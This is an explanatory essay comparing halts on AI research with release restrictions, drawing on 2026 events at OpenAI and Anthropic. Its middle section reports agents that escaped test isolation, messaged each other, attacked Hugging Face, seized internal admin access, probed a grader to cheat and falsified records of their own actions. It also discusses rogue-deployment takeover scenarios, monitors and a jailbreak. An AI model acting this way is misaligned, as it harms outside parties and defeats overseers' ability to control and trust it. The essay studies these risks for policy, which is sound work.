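# Halting AI Research When Control Is in Doubt, and How It Differs from Restricting Releases

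## The stages of building an AI system and where each can be stopped

Halting AI research means stopping the work that produces new AI systems. Restricting a release means keeping a finished system from some or all outside users while its developer continues to develop and use it. Both respond to the worry that people may build an AI system they cannot control, but they apply at different stages and allow different activities to continue.

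The systems in question are frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. A few companies build them, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. A system is controllable if its operators can direct, correct and stop it even when it would act otherwise. The last condition matters most, because a model that has followed every instruction so far may never have been in a situation where it would act otherwise, so its record does not establish whether anyone could stop it.

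A halt stops research, training or both, regardless of who would have used the result. A pause is a halt meant to be temporary, and a moratorium is a halt that binds many developers, by agreement or by law. Pacing means deliberately slowing capability gains without stopping them. A release restriction limits who outside the company may use the finished model and does not affect research or training.

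OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a useful model to follow through these stages because OpenAI stopped parts of the work on it at several points and published the dates.

### Research and training

Work on a new AI model starts before the model exists. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) divides the work into engineering (writing code, setting up the computers, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). Research yields methods, including ways to get more capability out of the same chips. A developer can stop research by moving its staff to other work. A government would find this much harder, since research needs little more than people, ideas and some computers. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list what authorities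 might have to do: ban particular lines of research on algorithms, monitor researchers' computers, and keep track of where key researchers work. Such measures might be needed because limits on chips become less effective as algorithms improve and make unmonitored chips more dangerous.

A training run turns methods into a model. In pretraining, the developer's chips pass huge amounts of text and other data through a network and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until the network predicts the data well. Post-training follows. Much of it is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and a grading system rewards successful attempts. The result is a file of weights. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, which is called inference.

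During RL, the model already writes and executes code and uses tools, sometimes on machines with a path to the internet. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI immediately paused runs in its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also held back its largest planned RL run while smaller-scale training continued, and restarted that run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). By the definitions above, OpenAI halted one part of training and paced the rest.

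A government can control training more easily than research because a frontier training run needs a great many advanced chips, and dozens of factories make nearly all of them. Barnett and colleagues therefore treat chips as the main point of intervention. A state, or a group of states under a treaty, could cap training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Barnett and colleagues separate the power to restrict training from the powers to restrict post-training and inference because a training cap comes too late to stop a dangerous model that already exists, and authorities then have to control who runs it.

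### Testing and internal deployment

By early August OpenAI had a version of Astra that it could test. On the night of 6 August it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" cyber capabilities. Critical is a level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. One way a model can reach it is by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it was pausing internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later a significant number of those workloads were still paused. The stages overlapped in this case, since OpenAI was testing one version of Astra while holding back training runs for later ones.

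At this stage, the company's staff and the outsiders they invite can access the model. OpenAI said it would bring in government agencies and AI safety organisations. Before Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations joined its own teams in attacking the model's safeguards. They spent thousands of hours on this in total, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Outside testers can warn of problems, but the developer decides whether to stop the work unless a law gives someone else that power.

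Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, including to write code and do AI research. It can begin well before the public hears of the model. Anthropic gives separate dates for internal access to its Mythos Preview model and for the model's release. By May 2026, its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI, though Anthropic thinks that figure is somewhat too high. The internal deployment of one model is therefore largely the research stage of the next, so a company that delays a model's release for six months but uses it internally throughout has not slowed its research.

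Few outsiders can see the internal deployment stage, let alone stop it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes external oversight as limited, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. Part of the problem is that many readers take "deploy" to mean a public launch. *AI Behind Closed Doors* found that in most cases the term could have a broader meaning, and that some definitions explicitly include internal use. A promise not to "deploy" a dangerous model may therefore or may not rule out using it internally, depending on what its author meant.

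On 30 November 2026, Anthropic adopted a small measure aimed at this stage. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The wait could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants governments to have the power to block internal training and internal deployment as well as commercial releases. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, supports that power and much else in Amodei's plan, but thinks the plan does not go far enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) expects the power to block to involve contested judgement calls, but prefers this to letting companies weigh the risks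 to the public themselves.

### Limited release, general release and published weights

In a limited release, the developer chooses its outside users. Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported on 3 September that Astra would go first to selected organisations, and within days to paying ChatGPT customers and developers using OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI kept the most advanced cybersecurity functions for an even smaller group of testers. General release came soon after, and OpenAI promised a rollout "in phases to everyone" in its launch notice, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*.

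Even then the weights stay on computers that the developer controls or rents. The developer can refuse a customer's request, watch for misuse, close an account or switch the whole service off, and a government can order it to do any of these. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export control directive barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, the company cut off all its customers. *Fable's Return and Fallout* dates the return of Fable 5 to 1 July. Mythos 5 returned only to selected US organisations, with the government's approval, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

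The directive was a release restriction, but unusually, it also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it slightly limited internal deployment. As Anthropic described it, the order concerned access to two finished models. It did not require the company to stop training their successors, or to prevent its American staff from using the two models to help with that training.

Publishing the weights is the last stage, and the developer cannot undo it. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own chips and train it further. CFG's *Beyond the binary* says that such models "cannot be contained" after release, and that others can alter them to get around the built-in safeguards. The developer cannot cut off people who have their own copy by closing their accounts, and a government would have to find every copy to stop the model's use. Theft of the weights creates much the same problem.

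OpenAI has not released Astra's weights, but keeping one company's weights private may only delay the spread of models with similar abilities. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that gap holds, other developers will publish comparable models within about a year of each closed release. Barnett and colleagues conclude that authorities could stop a dangerous model from spreading by preventing anyone from training it.

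### Which measure acts at which stage

| Stage | Who can reach the model | Measure that acts here | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on methods | Nobody; there is no model yet | Halt on research | Ban on some algorithm research, an option in Barnett and colleagues |
| Training run | The developer's training staff | Halt on training, or pacing | OpenAI's two-week RL pause |
| Testing | Staff and invited testers | Halt on unsafe test work | OpenAI's pause of some Astra activities |
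| Internal deployment | Staff across the company | Waiting period or ban on internal use | Anthropic's 14-day wait |
| Limited release | Approved outside users | Release restriction | Mythos 5 from July 2026 |
| General release | Any customer | Release restriction or withdrawal | Fable 5 in June 2026 |
| Publication of weights | Anyone | Ban beforehand; no dependable measure afterwards | Limits on open release, an option in Barnett and colleagues |

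Stopping a model's development at an early stage also prevents the later stages, because a model that nobody trains cannot leak or be sold. However, it does not affect models that already exist. A release restriction covers the finished model but allows research, training and internal use to continue. Anyone worried about both today's models and their successors would need both kinds of measure.

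### What people mean by "pause AI"

People have used the word "pause" for measures at different stages of this process. A 2023 open letter asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused certain RL runs for two weeks. Fortune's headline was that OpenAI had paused AI training, though Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, wrote of only "some aspects" of it, and eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* called the pause narrower than the word implies. People have used "moratorium" even more loosely. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, reported that the push for a data centre moratorium was going mainstream among Democrats in the US House. That moratorium would stop construction but leave companies free to do research and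 sell models with the chips they have.

Reporters have also described requests for the option to pause as calls for a pause. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, but Fortune (2026) reported that the company was urging an industrywide pause. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, correctly reported that the signatories wanted the US government's help to build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary.

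In September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay arguing for slower progress, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI voiced support. A Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg, *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026), described this as a call for a pause. An AFP story published by Gulf News, *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*, described it as a call for a slowdown. AFP was closer, since Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

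Some of the disagreement therefore disappears once each side says which stage it means. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but in the same essay commits Anthropic to its 14-day wait, which is a brief stop at one stage. But some disagreement would remain. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Häggström compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where easing off the accelerator is not enough and the driver has to stop. Lifland wants a pause in AI research and development itself as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown.

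The choice of stage can matter more than the length of the stop. Anthropic also delayed a pretraining run by six weeks while its other research continued. In Lifland's modelling, that delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The 14-day wait, if developers applied it throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and they are not fully comparable because the wait recurs with each new model while the six-week delay happens once. The small effect of delaying one training run makes sense, though, if the researchers and the models helping them keep working through it.

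If the danger comes only from outside users, nothing needs to stop before release. But restricting release comes too late if a model could escape its operators' control during training, testing or use by the company's own staff. The central question is which of these stages has to stop when a developer cannot show that it can control what it is building.

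## Why keeping a system off the market may not contain it

Restricting a model's release prevents customers from using it to do harm. But the model still runs on its developer's computers, often with access to tools, code and other models, and it can do harm from there in four main ways.

The most direct way an unreleased system could escape its developer's control is by acting outside the environment where the developer trains or tests it. Developers run models in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers meant to limit what the model's code can affect. A model that gets out of its sandbox may reach the developer's other systems, and then other people's.

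An unreleased model can also influence the training of its successors. Developers train new models partly on the output of older ones. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview lists data generated by other models among the training material. Older models also write much of the code for building new ones. A bad tendency could therefore pass from one model to the next even if the company never releases the first. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, warns that the problem could worsen if a company put a model with harmful tendencies fully in charge of developing more advanced ones.

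If models do most of the research, their successors may improve faster than the company's ways of monitoring and controlling them. IFP considers scenarios in which a jump as large as the one Mythos brought in hacking ability happens every week or even every day. People probably couldn't review each new model properly at that rate. IFP calls these risks plausible but hard to evaluate on existing evidence. Some people would make the automation of AI research a trigger for a halt.

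Finally, someone can steal the weights and run the model without the filters and monitoring of a commercial service. Keeping a model off the market protects it against distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers it gets as a customer, but doesn't make the weights harder to steal. IFP wants US defence and intelligence agencies to agree on guidelines for protecting weights and to test those guidelines in a government facility.

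### The attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence that an unreleased model can harm outsiders comes from an incident at OpenAI. In July 2026 the company was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must exploit a given software flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working on its own task, and meant to isolate them from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face.

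OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, obtained a limited amount of private data and got credentials for the company's messaging platform. Over the following week, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

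About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, though for the test OpenAI had switched off its filters against hacking.

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000.

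Between 30% and 40% of ExploitGym's tasks are probably impossible as set, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. They soon found a method for working out the right answers. But they had read about the benchmark and expected an automated grader to reject any answer obtained by cheating, so they tried to learn how the grader worked. The attack on Hugging Face was mostly a search for clues about this. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check the agents were trying to defeat, and the effort did not improve their scores.

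Agents also joined in to help other agents. Some took part in experiments that could make them fail their own task, because the results would help the group. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it, although agents recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their assignment. A few refused. OpenAI traces some of this behaviour to a training run that contributed to the research model. Complex cheating became more common during that run, and the training then reinforced it.

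A ban on releasing the research model would not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI had no plan to release it. Keeping the model internal may even have made the attack more likely, because OpenAI had left off its product safeguards to measure what the models could do. In later tests, it found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could cut the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. OpenAI was also not running the monitors that read models' reasoning during the original tests. It says its current monitors, which it improved with the benefit of hindsight, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

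People had also missed earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw cases of unauthorised internet access and an agent using a message board. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not realise that the agents were communicating, and testing resumed after repairs. OpenAI could stop the test runs once it knew what was happening, but it did not connect the activity on its own systems to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, nine days after agents had first run code on Hugging Face's servers.

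#### What it suggests about more capable systems

Cotra draws a much stronger conclusion than the joint report. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), a personal essay, she says the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", compared with the cheating that researchers had documented six months before. In late August, she expected that within six months the most advanced agents would probably be able to set up a rogue deployment, meaning copies that keep running inside the company without its knowledge. These copies could then bring newer models into the group, try to shape those models' aims and weaken the systems meant to detect the group. As the company handed over more of its work to AI, the group could gain control of the development of its own successors.

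That is a forecast about future models, and the investigation did not test it. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. They also did not examine whether the research model influenced later products, for example by generating training data for them. A commenter on Cotra's essay described the system more simply, as trying very hard to complete its task rather than as a rogue agent. The evidence on motive fits that description quite well. That is little comfort to Hugging Face, though, and a more capable system that tried equally hard could do more damage.

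The evidence on concealment is also mixed. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The cases the investigators found were small tests, easy to spot and aimed at the automated grader, and the investigators saw no sign that the agents were trying to fool people. But a human reviewer would read the same transcripts, and more skilful falsification would be harder to find.

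The investigators also had more AI work than they could review themselves. There were more than a thousand transcripts, most of them very long, so they left most of the reading to AI agents. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but they could not rule out that it had misled them.

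### Two models kept from the public

#### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, and the company thought broad access could speed up attacks. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive security work only. Anthropic's safety policy did not require this restriction.

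Anthropic staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. The company had first held that version back from wide internal use for a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage internal systems, something it had never done before. Even so, early internal versions took some troubling actions, and Anthropic found faults in its own safety processes only after staff had started using the model. Meanwhile, it went on developing the next generation of models for general sale.

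Anthropic ended the restriction in stages, first by widening the programme. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. On 9 June the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class with strong safeguards, to the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to vetted partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

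The public waited nine weeks for a model of this class, while Anthropic's staff had waited one day. This makes sense if customers are the main danger, and Anthropic judged the risk from the model's own misbehaviour to be very low, though higher than for earlier models. If that judgement had been wrong, the nine-week delay would not have protected anyone from what the model did inside the company.

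#### Claude Fable 5

The US government forced the new models off the market three days after their launch. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and turned to export controls when that failed. Another company had reported a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems.

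Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as minor. Researchers at Amazon had used it to get Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could do the same. When the order arrived, the company had warned that applying this standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

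Development apparently continued under the order. The commentator Andrew Curran reported that a more capable version of Mythos had finished training. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, thought the report credible but had no confirmation of it. According to Mowshowitz's *The Once and Future Fable 4*, Curran also argued that the ban probably sped up development slightly by freeing resources.

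The order could still slow research by shutting out Anthropic's foreign staff. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Mowshowitz's *American Government Takes Down Claude*, said it was plausibly, and accidentally, "the first regulation on recursive self-improvement". In *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, Albergotti (2026) thought a general rule of this kind might even make frontier development illegal, because so many foreigners work on the models.

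Accounts differ on how many of Anthropic's staff lost access to Mythos, but the effect on the company's research was probably small either way. A forum post, *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, cites an estimate by Greenblatt that Mythos made that research about 1.55 times as fast. At that rate, 18 days without the model would have set research back by less than a week, even if every researcher had lost access and older models had been no help.

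The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks and computing power for testing. None of these promises limited training or internal use. Bove (2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

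A rule on releases may not cover what AI systems do inside the company developing them. On 26 June, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. On the same day, agents at OpenAI gained administrator access to one of the company's internal services, and the public didn't hear about it for more than three weeks.

### How much risk a release ban removes

A calculation with invented numbers makes the difference clearer. Suppose two systems would each cause 100 units of expected harm if their developers built and released them in the normal way. One is dangerous mainly because of what its users would do with it, and the other mainly because of what it would do by itself.

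| Source of harm | Dangerous through its users | Dangerous through its own actions |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, inside the company | 5 | 60 |
| Theft of the weights | 15 | 10 |
| After release | 80 | 30 |
| Total with a normal release | 100 | 100 |
| Total with a complete release ban | 20 | 70 |

The ban prevents only the harm that would occur after release. That harm is 80% of the risk from the system that is dangerous because of how people use it, and 30% of the risk from the system that is dangerous because of its own actions.

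This assumes that the ban doesn't change the other two rows, but it might. The developer might do internal research on the computers that would have served customers, or run the model for longer with fewer safeguards than a product would have. Suppose this raises the harm inside the company by half. For the system that is dangerous through its users, the harm inside rises from 5 to 7.5 and the total under a ban from 20 to 22.5, so the ban is still clearly worth having. For the other system, the harm inside rises from 60 to 90, which brings the total back to 100, so the ban no longer reduces it.

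A ban on releasing a model could raise or lower the risk of theft. It stops customers from distilling the model, but a model that only one company has may also be more attractive to thieves.

Real developers do not publish such a split and would struggle to estimate one, but the cases above can be placed roughly. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of what attackers might do with it, so most of the risk it had in mind lay after release. OpenAI's research model was never going to have customers, so the direct harm after release was already zero and a release ban could not have reduced it. In either case, a developer that stopped before training would bring the total for its own system to zero, but it would also lose whatever good the system might have done.

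### What release restrictions do well

A release restriction is a good tool when the danger comes from users. Project Glasswing let people who maintain widely used software look for flaws before attackers had an equally strong model. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, found the security risks credible and called the extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off". Anthropic also used the delay to work on safeguards, and in the month before Fable 5 came out it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them. Halting training in February would have prevented any misuse of Anthropic's Mythos-class models, but it would also have kept defenders from using them.

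Restricting a release is also less disruptive than stopping research. Anthropic lost sales of two models in June but kept selling the others. The disruption was not trivial, and it did not affect only Anthropic. A US official told a journalist that security testers at the National Security Agency had lost access to Mythos, so the government's order to protect its systems had taken a tool away from people who were testing those systems. But OpenAI said its pause in training after the Hugging Face attack came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", even though the pause was brief and partial.

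Safety research is another reason not to stop everything. OpenAI responded to the attack partly by building training exercises that teach models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unknown agents. Using these exercises requires training models. Wijk and colleagues also couldn't have got through their transcripts in six days without a capable model to read them, even though it was unreliable.

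Release restrictions are also easier to agree on and enforce. The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, considers an international agreement to halt or slow the development of superintelligence unstable at best, but sees no such obstacle to an agreement on public access. Anyone can check whether a model is available to the public, and a country that sees its rival cheat can immediately release its own. Mowshowitz agrees, except that nobody can take back published weights. He also thinks limits on public access do little against existential risk. So the restriction governments could most easily agree on does nothing about the harm inside companies.

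### What the public cannot examine

Keeping a model off the market also keeps it from most of the people who might find its problems. Amazon's researchers reported the Fable 5 jailbreak within three days of the launch. At OpenAI, the first agent left a message for others on 12 May, and the public learned of OpenAI's part in the attack ten weeks later, on 21 July. The two problems are very different, and outsiders would not necessarily have found the second one sooner, but they had no chance to look for it.

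Mowshowitz worries that if releasing its best model could bring a ban, a developer might keep the model for internal use, which he considers the most dangerous place for it. IFP also worries that a growing gap between what a company runs internally and what everyone else can use could give the company a large economic advantage, or an advantage in hacking or persuasion, though it admits that this is speculative.

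A company can publish information about a model without selling it. In April, Anthropic published a long report on Mythos Preview, its first for a model that was not on general sale. But readers of such a report have to rely mostly on tests run by the company and the outsiders it invites.

Even after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI set the terms for outside investigators. It chose which dates METR and Redwood could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, although it had to let them say whether anything important was missing. They reported that OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they noted it, and they praised OpenAI for sharing data.

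Others were less satisfied. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything. Hugging Face's chief executive had asked OpenAI in July to release the details for others in the industry to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the kind of access the US transport safety board has after a crash.

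METR wants future investigations to go further and trace misbehaviour to the particular training runs that reinforced it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants to know whether an agent would have done something worse under different conditions. To find out, someone would have to run the model again. OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack and closed it to its own researchers. This is a sensible way to contain the model, but it also meant that METR's investigators could not question it.

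## The argument "if it cannot be controlled, stop building it"

The argument for stopping research, rather than just sales, has five premises:

1. An uncontrollable system of this kind could cause an irreversible catastrophe.
2. Nobody has shown that the system is controllable.
3. The danger begins when someone builds or runs the system, not when someone sells it.
4. No lesser measure removes the danger.
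5. Stopping is possible and does not itself raise the danger.

A halt follows only if all five premises are true. People who reject one of them may still worry about AI, but they support a response other than a halt. Much of the public argument about pausing is between people who reject different premises.

### What each premise needs

Nobody can test the premise about catastrophe directly, because the systems it concerns do not exist yet. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, using the methods engineers use to justify a machine's safety. Engineers can take measurements of a familiar machine, but Barrett and colleagues concluded that where uncertainty is extreme, the support may have to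 come from structural and theoretical arguments.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Those are opinions about something none of the respondents had seen. Anyone who expects AI accidents to be serious but recoverable can treat AI like most technologies, by releasing it, watching for harm and repairing what goes wrong.

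In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, former UK defence secretary Des Browne compares AI with the first atomic bomb test in 1945. He recalls that some of the scientists feared the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but they went ahead after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely. The scientists who warn about superintelligence have made no such finding, and Browne writes that they see no technical means of controlling it. A developer's record so far is not enough either. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), the UN's scientific panel on AI has warned that preventing a critical incident today gives no assurance of control over more capable systems. Someone who thought a developer had shown control would let it continue and publish the evidence.

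The case for halting research, rather than only restricting releases, depends on when the danger begins. Someone may accept that a system could be catastrophic and that nobody knows how to control it, but think it can do harm only in customers' hands. They should want to keep it from customers but have no reason to stop the research. They must also drop the claim that no lesser measure works, since a release restriction is a lesser measure. The attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence against this position, because a model with no customers did most of the damage. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, thinks the danger can begin even earlier, because someone could steal a company's discoveries about algorithms and use them harmfully even if the company never built a dangerous model.

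Amodei rejects the premise that only stopping is enough. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how carefully companies train and inspect their models, and on whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He believes the right choices can make the risk "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

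*Position* (2026), a paper on controllability, calls for technical measures short of a halt: monitors that run alongside a model, gates that check its actions, and audit systems that let people inspect control decisions afterwards. These might keep a system in check even if its training had gone somewhat wrong, but they are still a research agenda. Some people hope instead that society can build defences and adapt. Scher and colleagues doubt this, because for some technologies attack may take far fewer resources than defence, and even where defence would eventually win, it may come too late. People who find such measures good enough will prefer pacing and better controls to a halt.

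The premise that stopping is possible and safe depends on what rivals would do and whether a halt could be enforced. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports the usual objection, that each state has an incentive to continue even if all would be better off stopping together. People who reject only this premise think a halt would be right if the world could manage one. They will try to make one possible or to find the least dangerous way to continue.

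### Who has to prove what

People who say "stop if it cannot be controlled" may mean that developers should stop if someone shows that the system is uncontrollable, or that they should stop until someone shows that it is controllable. The two rules lead to the same decision when the evidence is conclusive. It isn't conclusive now, so developers would carry on under the first rule and wait under the second.

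The rule "stop if shown uncontrollable" puts the burden of proof on critics, who are at a disadvantage because the developer has the model, the logs and the computers. The rule also requires some way of stopping once critics have proved their case. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls this "building the brakes". Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks the case for having the option to stop is quite strong. Some opponents of restraint admit that there are realistic situations in which humanity survives only by holding AI back, but Carlsmith objects that their plan for those situations amounts to dying.

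The rule "stop until shown controllable" puts the burden of proof on the developer. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) derives this rule from the precautionary principle, which it treats as a guide to who must prove what, not as an absolute ban. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence likewise asks for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and control.

Requiring developers to prove safety leaves open when they must do so. In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, the lawyer Tam Hunt and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2023) want companies to show that their products are safe, and describe the precautionary principle as requiring proof before real-world deployment. That requirement alone would restrict only releases. Drug companies work under a similar rule and may study a compound in the laboratory long before they may sell it.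 Hunt and Yampolskiy argue for a pause by adding the claim that nobody could control an AI able to improve itself.

A developer might also meet its burden with a bad argument. Developers usually make their argument in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Westover thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling one for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on their own judgement, under great pressure to let progress continue. Companies might then go on as dangerously as before "with a stamp of approval", and the burden would be on them in name only. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, which also published Westover's essay, describes a well-run version of such a regime as ideal, but worries that risk assessment is subjective, which leaves room for government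 malice or incompetence.

Someone must also be able to approve further work. Carlsmith distinguishes halting progress ("red-lighting") from approving further steps once they are safe enough ("green-lighting"). Green-lighting is harder to organise between countries because a shared body of evaluators might need to see companies' secret algorithms.

A promise to stop if the others stop is different, because it doesn't depend on whether the system can be controlled. A company could keep this promise while running a model it knew it could not control, as long as one rival carried on. Nobody has to prove anything about safety, and the only thing to check is whether rivals have stopped. *Who Can Say No?* notes that the people building the most powerful systems say the pace is too fast and that none of them can slow down alone. This claim about competition may well be true, but it doesn't address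 whether the systems can be controlled.

Proposals can combine these rules. Lifland wants to pause now and not have existentially dangerous AI built until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. But if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, he would support resuming development, as slowly as possible without losing the race.

### What a test can settle

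Some invented figures show how differently the two burdens of proof can treat the same evidence. Suppose 10% of candidate systems are uncontrollable. A test catches 70% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 candidates, the results are:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrollable | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Controllable | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 115 | 885 | 1,000 |

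Of the 885 systems that pass, 30 are uncontrollable, or about 3.4%. Under "stop if shown uncontrollable", developers go ahead with all 885. Under "stop until shown controllable", the result depends on the standard of proof. If people will accept at most a 0.1% chance that a system is uncontrollable, none of the 885 may go ahead, because a system that passes still has about a 3.4% chance of being uncontrollable.

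To bring that down to 0.1%, the test would have to catch about 99.1% of the 100 uncontrollable systems, missing fewer than one. Eliminating false alarms alone would barely help, because 3.2% of the systems that pass would still be uncontrollable.

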